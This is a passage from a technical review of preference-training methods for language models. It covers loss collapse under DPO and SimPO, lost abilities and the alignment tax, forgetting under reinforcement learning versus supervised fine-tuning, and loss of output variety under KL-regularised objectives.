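| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

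DPO did not collapse at its usual setting, even with three times the training. The reference model does not explain this, because adding one to the per-token loss made no difference. Its log-probabilities are constants in the loss and only set the margin's starting point. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 15 nats per token, both log-ratios fall equally and the loss stays the same.

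The team's explanation is that DPO stops pushing much sooner. It sums log-ratios over a whole response, so a small difference at each of 182 tokens (the average length here) is enough to end the push. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the team also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, where by their formula the push lasts until about 92 nats per token, and the dose still stayed below 1. Differences in length may offer some further protection. If a shift lowers every token's log-probability by 1 nat, the averages of a 200-token and a 150-token response both fall by 1, but their sums fall by 200 and 150. This changes the margin by 50 nats, so the shift affects DPO's loss when the two lengths differ.

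SimPO's low win rates reflect a different kind of damage. After the normal amount of training, its samples rarely repeated themselves, but they had become strings of unrelated words. This was partly because most of these runs started from pretrained models, while developers usually start from a supervised fine-tuned one. When SimPO was run with its official settings on a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, its win rate was 63% after normal training and 34% after three times as much, although the model did not collapse onto one token.

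Ranking accuracy did not reveal these problems. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers (the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78). The runs used different losses, so the correlation does not show that better ranking always makes a given method worse.

### Why a likelihood term was not enough

A likelihood term should in principle oppose the shared shift, because it penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability, regardless of the rejected one's. Li and colleagues added such a term to their ranking loss on the driving lists. After three times the normal training, only 2% of Llama-2-7B's samples were degenerate, but 71% of the released probability had still gone to a single rare token. The term applies only to the text of the chosen response, so it has no effect on what comes after. In such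 runs the rare token can dominate the output after the answer ends, and a test that stops there would miss it.

Two related methods did no better. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model, but 81% of the released probability still went to one token. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a few outlier tokens cause much of the displacement. Its method keeps the average log-probability of both responses near the reference model's, but 78% of the released probability still went to one token.

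The remedy in *ECHO* hides the shift from the rejected side of the loss, as in the third test above, and penalises the shift's size, how strongly it favours particular tokens, or both. On the driving lists, it also keeps the likelihood term. None of the four treated models collapsed. No token received more than 20% of the released probability, and the one that received the most was an ordinary token such as a full stop. Ranking accuracy fell by no more than about two points in the models with a direct comparison.

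For ordinary preference pairs, the remedy brought little benefit. On UltraFeedback, the full remedy with a likelihood term won 65% of comparisons with the original model, the likelihood term alone won 64%, and plain DPO won 66% to 68%. Hiding the shift without the likelihood term won only 20%. The remedy is more useful for losses that rank whole lists. With these losses, the model learned to order the worse driving responses correctly, which it did not learn from pairs. But with six times the normal training, OLMo-2 degenerated in other ways, even with a further penalty.

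### Losses designed to resist displacement

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the divergence used to derive DPO's loss. As before, $z$ is a response's policy probability divided by its reference probability, and the KL penalty averages $f(z) = z\log z$ over the reference model's responses.

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a defective objective, which applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. DPO's penalty uses the function $f(z) = z\log z$, where $z$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its reference probability. This function is lowest at $z = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under the defective objective cuts every response in the dataset to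 37% of its reference probability or less. Pipano and colleagues show that avoiding this requires an $f$ whose minimum is at $z = 1$ or above, but they don't show that such an $f$ is sufficient.

SquaredPO uses $f(z) = \tfrac12(\log z)^2$, which is lowest at $z = 1$. The loss replaces each log-ratio $\log z$ with $(\log z)/z$. When the chosen response falls to half its reference probability, the upward push on it becomes 3.4 times as strong for the same overall gradient weight.

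They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's. They also used χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO, as another baseline.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Among chosen responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

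SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its summaries were hardly better than the starting model's. The formula suggests why: $(\log z)/z$ peaks at $z = e$, so the loss does not reward making a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the starting model. At the β of 0.01 used here, the loss also almost stops pushing a rejected response down once its log-likelihood has fallen by about 5.5 nats, if the chosen response's likelihood has not changed. DPO keeps pushing until the margin reaches roughly 530 nats. The same β therefore keeps the model much closer to its starting point under SquaredPO, and a larger β might have reduced the decline under DPO too. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings for both methods and did not tune SquaredPO, which may also have lowered its win rate.

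## Lost abilities and what predicts them

Staying close to the reference model is supposed to protect abilities that the preference data doesn't cover. Researchers check this by running standard benchmarks before and after training, and they call the drop in score the *alignment tax*. A model that drops from 70 to 52 has an alignment tax of 18 points. The choice of earlier model for the "before" score and the strictness of the marking can each change this figure a great deal.

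### What InstructGPT lost

The best-known measurements come from Ouyang and colleagues, who compared four versions of a 175-billion-parameter model in 2022. The table shows scores on prompts with several worked examples. The last column gives scores for the version whose PPO training also included ordinary pretraining text.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
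| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, sensible continuations (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (%) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

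Plain PPO lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 in translation, but raised them by 10 on RTE. Some of the loss may reflect style more than ability. F1 compares the words in an answer with a short answer key, so a correct but chatty reply scores lower. If the key is "25 to 44", a nine-word sentence containing those three words scores 0.5 instead of 1.

To reduce the losses, the team added a term to the PPO objective that rewards the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text. Labellers liked the resulting model about as much as the plain PPO one. The team also tried the simpler approach of strengthening the KL penalty, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and measuring divergence from the pretrained GPT-3. When they raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2, a hundred times the default, the reward fell sharply and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover.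 With enough pretraining text, both scores recovered with a much smaller drop in reward.

The KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to training prompts. Questions about a supplied text, the category closest to these reading tests, made up 2.6% of the customer prompts. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material than the training prompts do.

Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model trained with pretraining text still trailed GPT-3 by about 4 points on SQuADv2, 5 on translation and 12 on DROP. The supervised model had nearly the same gap on DROP, so preference training was probably not the main cause of that loss. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores also fell slightly below GPT-3's level again.

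The extra pretraining text doubled the training time and undid some of PPO's gains on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. At 1.3 billion parameters, PPO raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 19% to 52%, but with pretraining text the share was only 29%. At 175 billion parameters the loss was much smaller, from 75% to 69%.

### One skill lost, another kept

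An average over benchmarks can hide a severe loss on one task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about company filings. The training objective was DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token, plus a likelihood term to keep the chosen responses probable. Training changed only an adapter with 0.034% as many parameters as the model.

Of the 549 training pairs, 378 contrasted a long analytical answer with a shorter copy without its numbers and dates. The other 171 contrasted a correct tool call with one that named the wrong tool. Yuan then tested three skills on 160 items each. In the extraction task, the model copied a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date from a passage. In the JSON task, it wrote a tool call. In the router task, it sorted a question into one of five categories by writing only the category's label.

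An ordinary significance test cannot show that an ability survived, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real drop. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test and fixed its rules before the main runs. A task passed only if two 90% confidence intervals for its change in accuracy, one based on the variation between eight training runs and the other on the variation between test items, both lay entirely within 5 points of zero. At least seven of the eight runs also had to show a change within 5 points.

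| Task | Before | After | Change (points) | 90% interval across items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Equivalent |
| JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Equivalence not shown |
| Router | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −34.9 to −25.5 | Large loss |

Two of the eight runs repeated pilot runs whose results Yuan already knew. Leaving them out changes none of the verdicts and increases the router loss to 32.5 points. The dates of the analysis plan come from Yuan's own records, which became public only after the experiment.

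The router increasingly picked the wrong label, in 15% of cases after 20 training steps and 26% at the end. It also invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which look right but are not among the five options. Invented labels peaked at 20% of answers partway through training and fell to 11% by the end. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across the eight runs, so a single run could have given a very different impression of the damage.

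Yuan suggests that router performance fell most because a bare label is so unlike the long answers preferred in most of the pairs. Another explanation fits the same ordering. The supervised stage taught the model router labels and tool calls, and DPO continued training the same adapter. The preference pairs included tool calls but not router labels, so DPO may have overwritten the router skill. Neither stage taught the extraction format, so that skill may have depended mostly on the original weights, which training never changed. Extraction may also have benefited from familiar material, since at least 81 of its 160 items shared a company and section with a filing used for the preference pairs. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

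The likelihood term was meant to keep the chosen responses probable, and they ended training about as probable as they began. Nearly all the growth in the preference margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. Keeping the chosen responses probable was therefore not enough to protect the router. Yuan ran no comparison without the term, so its effect on the lost abilities is unknown.

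### A collapse that the scorer produced

Extraction also seemed to collapse partway through training because the model started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", which strict string matching counted as an error. At one checkpoint, average accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching and 98.8% under Yuan's revised scorer for the same answers. In the first run, all 69 answers that only the revised scorer accepted differed from the key just in how they wrote the section number.

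Yuan had noticed the problem in the pilot and settled on the new scoring rule before the main runs. The change in answer format had mostly faded by the end of training, when it affected 9% of answers. It could still matter to a user, because a program that accepts only "Item 1" would have failed on those answers, but the model could still find the right section.

### The preference margin as a warning sign

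Developers who use DPO see the preference margin throughout training, but in Yuan's runs it was a poor guide to lost abilities. Router accuracy reached its lowest average, 59%, when the margin was about 6 nats per token, then recovered slightly while the margin more than doubled. (Yuan multiplies margins by β, which is 0.5 here, so the reported values are half as large.) The margin also depended on numerical precision. The final margin was about 14 nats per token when measured with the 4-bit weights used in training, but only about 6 with 16-bit weights.

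The drop in the log-probability of the correct answers predicted the losses in accuracy somewhat better. It was 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for JSON and 1.47 for the router, which ranks the three in the same order as their losses in accuracy. But the router lost nearly nine times as many points of accuracy as JSON, while its log-probability fell only 1.4 times as much.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a case where a larger margin went with worse reasoning. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run trained an adapter for 200 steps with a batch size of 4. He then scored the models on 14 short probes, three of them on logic, by comparing the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. A positive score means the model favours the right answer.

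For Llama 2, the correlation between the final preference margin and the logic score was −0.91 across the 13 runs, so a developer who picked the run with the largest margin would have picked one of the worst at logic. But a correlation does not measure the size of an effect, and Pollanen describes Llama 2's logic scores as frozen across the sweep. For Mistral, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.27.

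Mistral's logic score was positive only at a few values of β near 0.01, and close to that range its sign could change with the random seed. At β = 0.01 the score was 0.04, the average of probe scores of −0.62, 2.38 and −1.62, so one syllogism accounts for the positive result. Pollanen says that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02 while the logic score was strongly negative, but his results table gives a logic score of only −0.02 at that setting.

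He also tested whether damage persists after β is lowered. He treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, which can be reasonable for short runs like these. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was 0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second (p = 0.032). The second group also scored lower on following a required format.

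The second schedule did more harm, but the higher β may not have caused it, because the second group also trained for twice as long and no group spent all 400 steps at 0.01. With five seeds and three logic probes, the result is weak evidence that a high β does lasting damage, but it is a reason to test abilities directly during training.

### Divergence on the new task

How far the model has moved from its starting point may be a better predictor. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised runs used correct answers written by stronger models.

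The team trained dozens of language models with different settings and measured how their scores changed on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, these scores hardly changed as the models improved at the new task, but with supervised training they fell, most steeply for mathematics. Larger size did not prevent this. On the chemistry task, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost old abilities in reaching high accuracy.

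To find out what determines how much a model forgets, the team designed a task small enough that they could train a network on it hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to recognise whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network could name any digit of the right kind, so "0" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. The team then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

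Forgetting rose with the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits and weighted by the starting network's probabilities. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both supervised and reinforcement learning. The divergence weighted by the trained network's probabilities explained 93%. Measures of change in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence on the new task explained 71%.

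An example shows why the training method affects the divergence. Suppose that any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and that the starting network gives "4" a probability of 40%, "8" 19%, "0" 1% and the odd digits 40%. The nearest policy that is always right drops the odd digits and keeps the even ones in their old proportions, giving "4" about 67%, "8" 32% and "0" 2%. Its divergence from the starting network, averaged over the new policy's answers, is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. A supervised dataset that labels every picture of an even digit "0" is equally correct, but a network that fits it has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

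Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions nearer the starting model because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass/fail reward, it converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet.

If forgetting depends on divergence, supervised training should do as well as reinforcement learning when its labels come from the nearest perfect policy. In the digit task it did better, forgetting less at the same accuracy. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. The team did not construct a dataset from the nearest perfect policy for the language models, where they could not calculate that policy exactly.

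### Learning from the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared the same two kinds of training on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general knowledge questions (the MMLU benchmark) or solving Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average drop in score across the other two tasks, as well as mathematics problems and two safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows points gained on the trained task and points lost elsewhere for the two larger models.

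| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

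The KL penalty does not explain the difference. GRPO gave similar results with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare each answer with the rest of its group, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. The most likely remaining cause is the source of the training text.

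This result is surprising because the direction of KL that each method minimises suggests that reinforcement learning should forget more. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the KL weighted by the policy, which penalises dropped answers only lightly, whereas supervised training minimises the KL weighted by the target, which penalises them heavily. A policy trained with reinforcement learning therefore tends to concentrate on one cluster of good answers, or *mode*, and drop others.

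Chen and colleagues tested the argument with bell curves on a line, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. The argument held when the policy was a single bell curve, which has to leave the old position to reach the new one. By the time the policy overlapped 90% more with the new task, supervised training had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge, and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70.

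A language model can produce many kinds of answer, so the team then gave the policy two curves. The larger one covered the old knowledge, and the smaller one lay partway towards the new task. Supervised training stretched the smaller curve, then took probability from the larger one, and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Reinforcement learning moved the smaller curve to the new task and left the larger one largely intact. This advantage shrank when the new task lay further away, and reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. The supervised runs used only samples from the new task, which made forgetting more likely, but ordinary fine-tuning often has the same problem.

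Training on correct answers that the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting. But when two of the Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the trained task matched or beat that of ordinary supervised training. The model therefore doesn't need to write new answers at every step, which would take more computation.

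*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that learns to code from a teacher version of itself. Training on the teacher's correct programs improved the model less on the new task than training on its own attempts did, and lowered its scores more on three unrelated tests.

### Where divergence fails as a predictor

Chen and colleagues also tested whether divergence predicted forgetting, using the measure from *RL's Razor*. The table gives the points lost on other tasks for their two smaller models, with the divergence in brackets.

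| Model and trained task | Own answers, written once | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52) | 26.2 (61) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39) | 28.9 (48) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (797) | 24.2 (1,255) | −0.6 (71) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25) | 6.2 (48) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
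| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896) | 29.5 (847) | 0.9 (35) |

GRPO diverged least and forgot least in every row. Between the two supervised methods, the one that diverged less also forgot less in only two of six rows. Divergence predicted forgetting even less well across rows. Llama lost nothing on Countdown at a divergence of 71, while Qwen lost 14 points on MMLU at a divergence of 3. Across all runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation.

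Some of the mismatch may come from measurement. Each divergence is an estimate from 100 examples, and tasks with longer answers tend to produce larger divergences. *RL's Razor* also found its close fit among runs on a single task from a single starting model. Divergence may be useful for comparing runs of that kind, but these results don't establish a safe level for other models or tasks.

The column for the model's own answers also complicates the theory. Correct answers sampled from the starting model are, in effect, samples from the nearest perfect policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting. Yet Llama lost 34.6 points on MMLU and ended at a divergence of 39, almost ten times GRPO's. The model evidently moved much further than its data required, so a dataset close to the starting model does not guarantee that training will stay close to it. Chen and colleagues found that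 a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in this kind of training, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

### Tests on preference data

Both studies mostly use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, multiple-choice questions and number puzzles. Preferences between two essays have no answer key, so the findings may not carry over to preference training. Chen and colleagues also measured chat quality on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with GPT-4's. Llama 8B began with a win rate of 41.6%. After supervised training on the three tasks, its win rate was 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%, but after reinforcement learning it never fell below 41%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore preserved an ability people care about, but the researchers did not train the model on preferences.

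The nearest test in *RL's Razor* used SimPO on the chemistry questions, with the supervised training data as the chosen responses and wrong answers from another model as the rejected ones. SimPO caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training, while an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers caused about as little as GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters, and that learning from bad examples does not explain the difference in forgetting. But the pairs still depended on correctness, and SimPO has no reference model, so DPO might behave differently.

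*CroCo* (2026) compares on-policy and fixed data more directly, using DPO to improve models across languages. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own responses. It gained much less from pairs written by the smaller model aya-3B, at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, but it showed no catastrophic forgetting. Aya-3B itself improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own responses, which suggests that the quality of those responses was not the main reason for EuroLLM's smaller gains.

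Two other projects also found that DPO did fairly little damage to existing abilities. *Thomson* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning could quickly damage general ability, even with a broad mix of data, and that DPO on responses from other sources was much more robust. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) taught a model new facts through further pretraining and then applied preference training. Average scores on six benchmarks fell slightly over the two stages, and preference training accounted for only about a ninth of the fall. But half of the preference training data consisted of general preference pairs, included to preserve older abilities, and the experiment did not isolate their effect.

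On-policy training does not always protect old abilities. InstructGPT's PPO stage trained the policy on its own responses, with a KL penalty, but the resulting model scored 14 points below the supervised model on SQuADv2 and 8 points below it in translation. The comparison is imperfect because the PPO runs started from a separate supervised model that had been trained less.

The type of reward may explain why InstructGPT lost so much more ability than the models trained on checkable tasks. With a pass/fail reward, a prompt stops changing the policy once every answer to it is correct. A learned reward can nearly always go higher, so the policy may keep changing its style long after its answers are good enough. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments compares the two kinds of reward on the same model and prompts.

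## Lost variety and calibration

A model can score as well as before on every benchmark and still give almost the same answer each time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. In both of the stories they print as examples, the doctor is Amelia and the relative is her father. This sameness matters most when people want many ideas, or when a developer samples several attempts at a hard problem and needs only one to work. Preference training can also damage *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

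### Measuring variety

To measure variety, researchers usually sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them. The simplest measure counts distinct sequences of words and adjusts for length, because longer texts contain more repetition. *Embedding distance* measures differences in meaning instead. A second model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings get similar lists, and researchers average the distance between all pairs of lists.

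The *Vendi score* turns the same comparisons into an effective number of distinct responses. For $K$ responses, it is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K \times K$ matrix of their similarities divided by $K$. The table shows both measures for 16 responses, assuming that responses of the same kind are identical in meaning and responses of different kinds are completely unrelated.

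| Sixteen responses | Average distance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 0 | 1 |
| 12 of one kind, 4 of another | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| 8 of one kind, 8 of another | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four kinds, 4 of each | 0.80 | 4 |
| All different | 1 | 16 |

Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by a pretrained model with stories by its fully trained successor. The successor's stories were more varied in wording, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but more similar in meaning, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

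Measures of variety also count wrong answers. A model that guesses at random on a mathematics problem will therefore score as very diverse, and training that teaches it the answer will lower that score. For tasks with checkable answers, researchers also measure variety among the correct responses alone.

### How the objective amplifies a majority

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives them equal probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, or about 58, so it answers A 98% of the time.

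Slocum and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy under both RLHF and DPO raises the labellers' odds to the power $1/\beta$. They note that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100. The table gives the share of A under the best policy when the reference model gives both options equal probability.

| Labellers preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
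|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

The same arithmetic applies where nobody holds an opinion. If labellers chose one of two synonyms 51% of the time, a policy at β = 0.01 would almost always use it. This loss of variety could also hurt problem solving. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. A policy that almost always uses classical methods will keep failing on a problem that needs coordinates.

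Favouring the majority sometimes helps. Raters of HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this disagreement may be random error, which a majority vote would remove. With only one choice per pair, a developer cannot tell whether the minority had different tastes or misread the question.

A β of 1 would reproduce the 60/40 split here, but only because the reference model gives both answers the same probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) start from this weakness in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If the reference model gives A only 20%, the best policy at β = 1 gives it 27%, although 60% of labellers prefer it. If the reference model gives A 90%, the policy gives it 93%. When the reference model gives one answer almost no probability, the labellers' preferences hardly affect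 the policy. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse", and it can occur even when the reward model represents the labellers' preferences perfectly.

They looked for such extremes in Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, by sampling two responses to each prompt. The reference model usually assigned one response a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length may explain this, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. A large probability ratio between two texts also doesn't imply that the model is much more likely to express one opinion than another, because the same opinion can be worded in many other ways.

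*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to checkable rewards, where all correct answers score the same. The best policy keeps those answers in the reference model's proportions, so if that model heavily favours one solution, the others stay rare even when β is lowered. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective's optimum often lacks variety, so a better training algorithm would only reach that optimum more reliably.

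### What a KL penalty still protects

Removing the KL penalty, which Xiao and Slocum both blame for the problem, makes things worse. Without the penalty, the best policy in the 60/40 example would answer A every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer network to find paths between points in a graph, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a KL penalty, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but the number of distinct correct paths it produced in 100 attempts kept falling until only one remained for each problem. With a penalty, it kept producing many different paths but made more mistakes, and a stronger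 penalty increased both effects.

The unpenalised network lost variety because each correct path became more likely whenever it was sampled. A path that came up slightly more often by chance gained a lead that later samples tended to widen. Wang and colleagues prove that this drift continues on average even when every path is correct. Their proof assumes that nothing is subtracted from the reward, but GRPO subtracts the group's average. A group of entirely correct answers would then produce no update, so the drift should be weaker.

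*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the KL penalty prevents collapse because the best policy gives every response some probability. The best policy does do this, but it offers little protection. In the table's 80/20 case at β = 0.1, answer B has a probability of about one in a million.

### Separating variety from closeness

The KL penalty rewards both entropy and likelihood under the reference model, and β sets the strength of both. Slocum and colleagues give each its own coefficient, with $\alpha$ for entropy and β for closeness to the reference model. The best policy becomes

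$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

The table applies this to a reference model that gives A only 20%, when 60% of labellers prefer A.

| Setting | Share of A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, β = 1 | 27% |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.1 | 94% |
| Separate coefficients, $\alpha$ = 1 and β = 0.1 | 57% |

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, trains on preference pairs, as DPO does. Its optimal policy is DPO's optimal policy with a higher temperature, $\alpha/\beta$, applied to the probabilities of whole responses. Ordinary sampling temperature applies to one token at a time, and raising it quickly produces gibberish. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to one sensible token and one in a million to each of 10,000 nonsensical ones. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the chance of sampling a nonsensical token at that position from 1% to 34%.

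The formula alone does not explain why whole-response temperature should avoid this, because most possible strings are nonsense too, and flattening the distribution makes them more likely. The advantage probably comes partly from training, which adjusts the probabilities of real responses and never pushes the model to make random strings more likely.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with their method and with DPO, both at β = 0.1, and paired three measures of quality with three of variety. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better balance than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. When DPO's sampler also cut off unlikely tokens, their method gave a better balance in six of the nine. In a separate test on school mathematics, it solved 10% more of the hardest problems than DPO when each model had 128 attempts. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the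 most likely approach usually works. The test used only 200 problems from each dataset, split by difficulty, so the figure for the hardest ones is imprecise.

Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model's influence on plausible responses. Their objective adds an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, so its best policy is proportional to $e^r$ and matches the labellers' shares. This objective alone would also spread probability over meaningless text that the reward model was never trained to score, so they keep the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

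They measured how far a policy's preferences between two responses diverged from the reward model's. At β = 1, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The evidence for greater variety is weaker. For Llama at β = 0.1, the entropy of its outputs was between 0.82 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 for ordinary RLHF, and average length rose from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256.

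GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Two responses are equally likely under the best policy when

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}.$$

One method raises the reward of good but rare responses until all good responses are equally probable. If one correct answer was four times as common as another, the rarer one gets an extra reward of $\beta\log 4$, or about 1.39β. The method reportedly makes outputs more varied and better, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The target needs care with long texts, because there are far more ways to word a long answer than a short one, so giving every good response equal probability would favour length.

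*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 2 would have shares of one third and two thirds. This suits rewards with a natural zero, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack. Adding 100 to both rewards would leave the Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged but make the shares almost equal.

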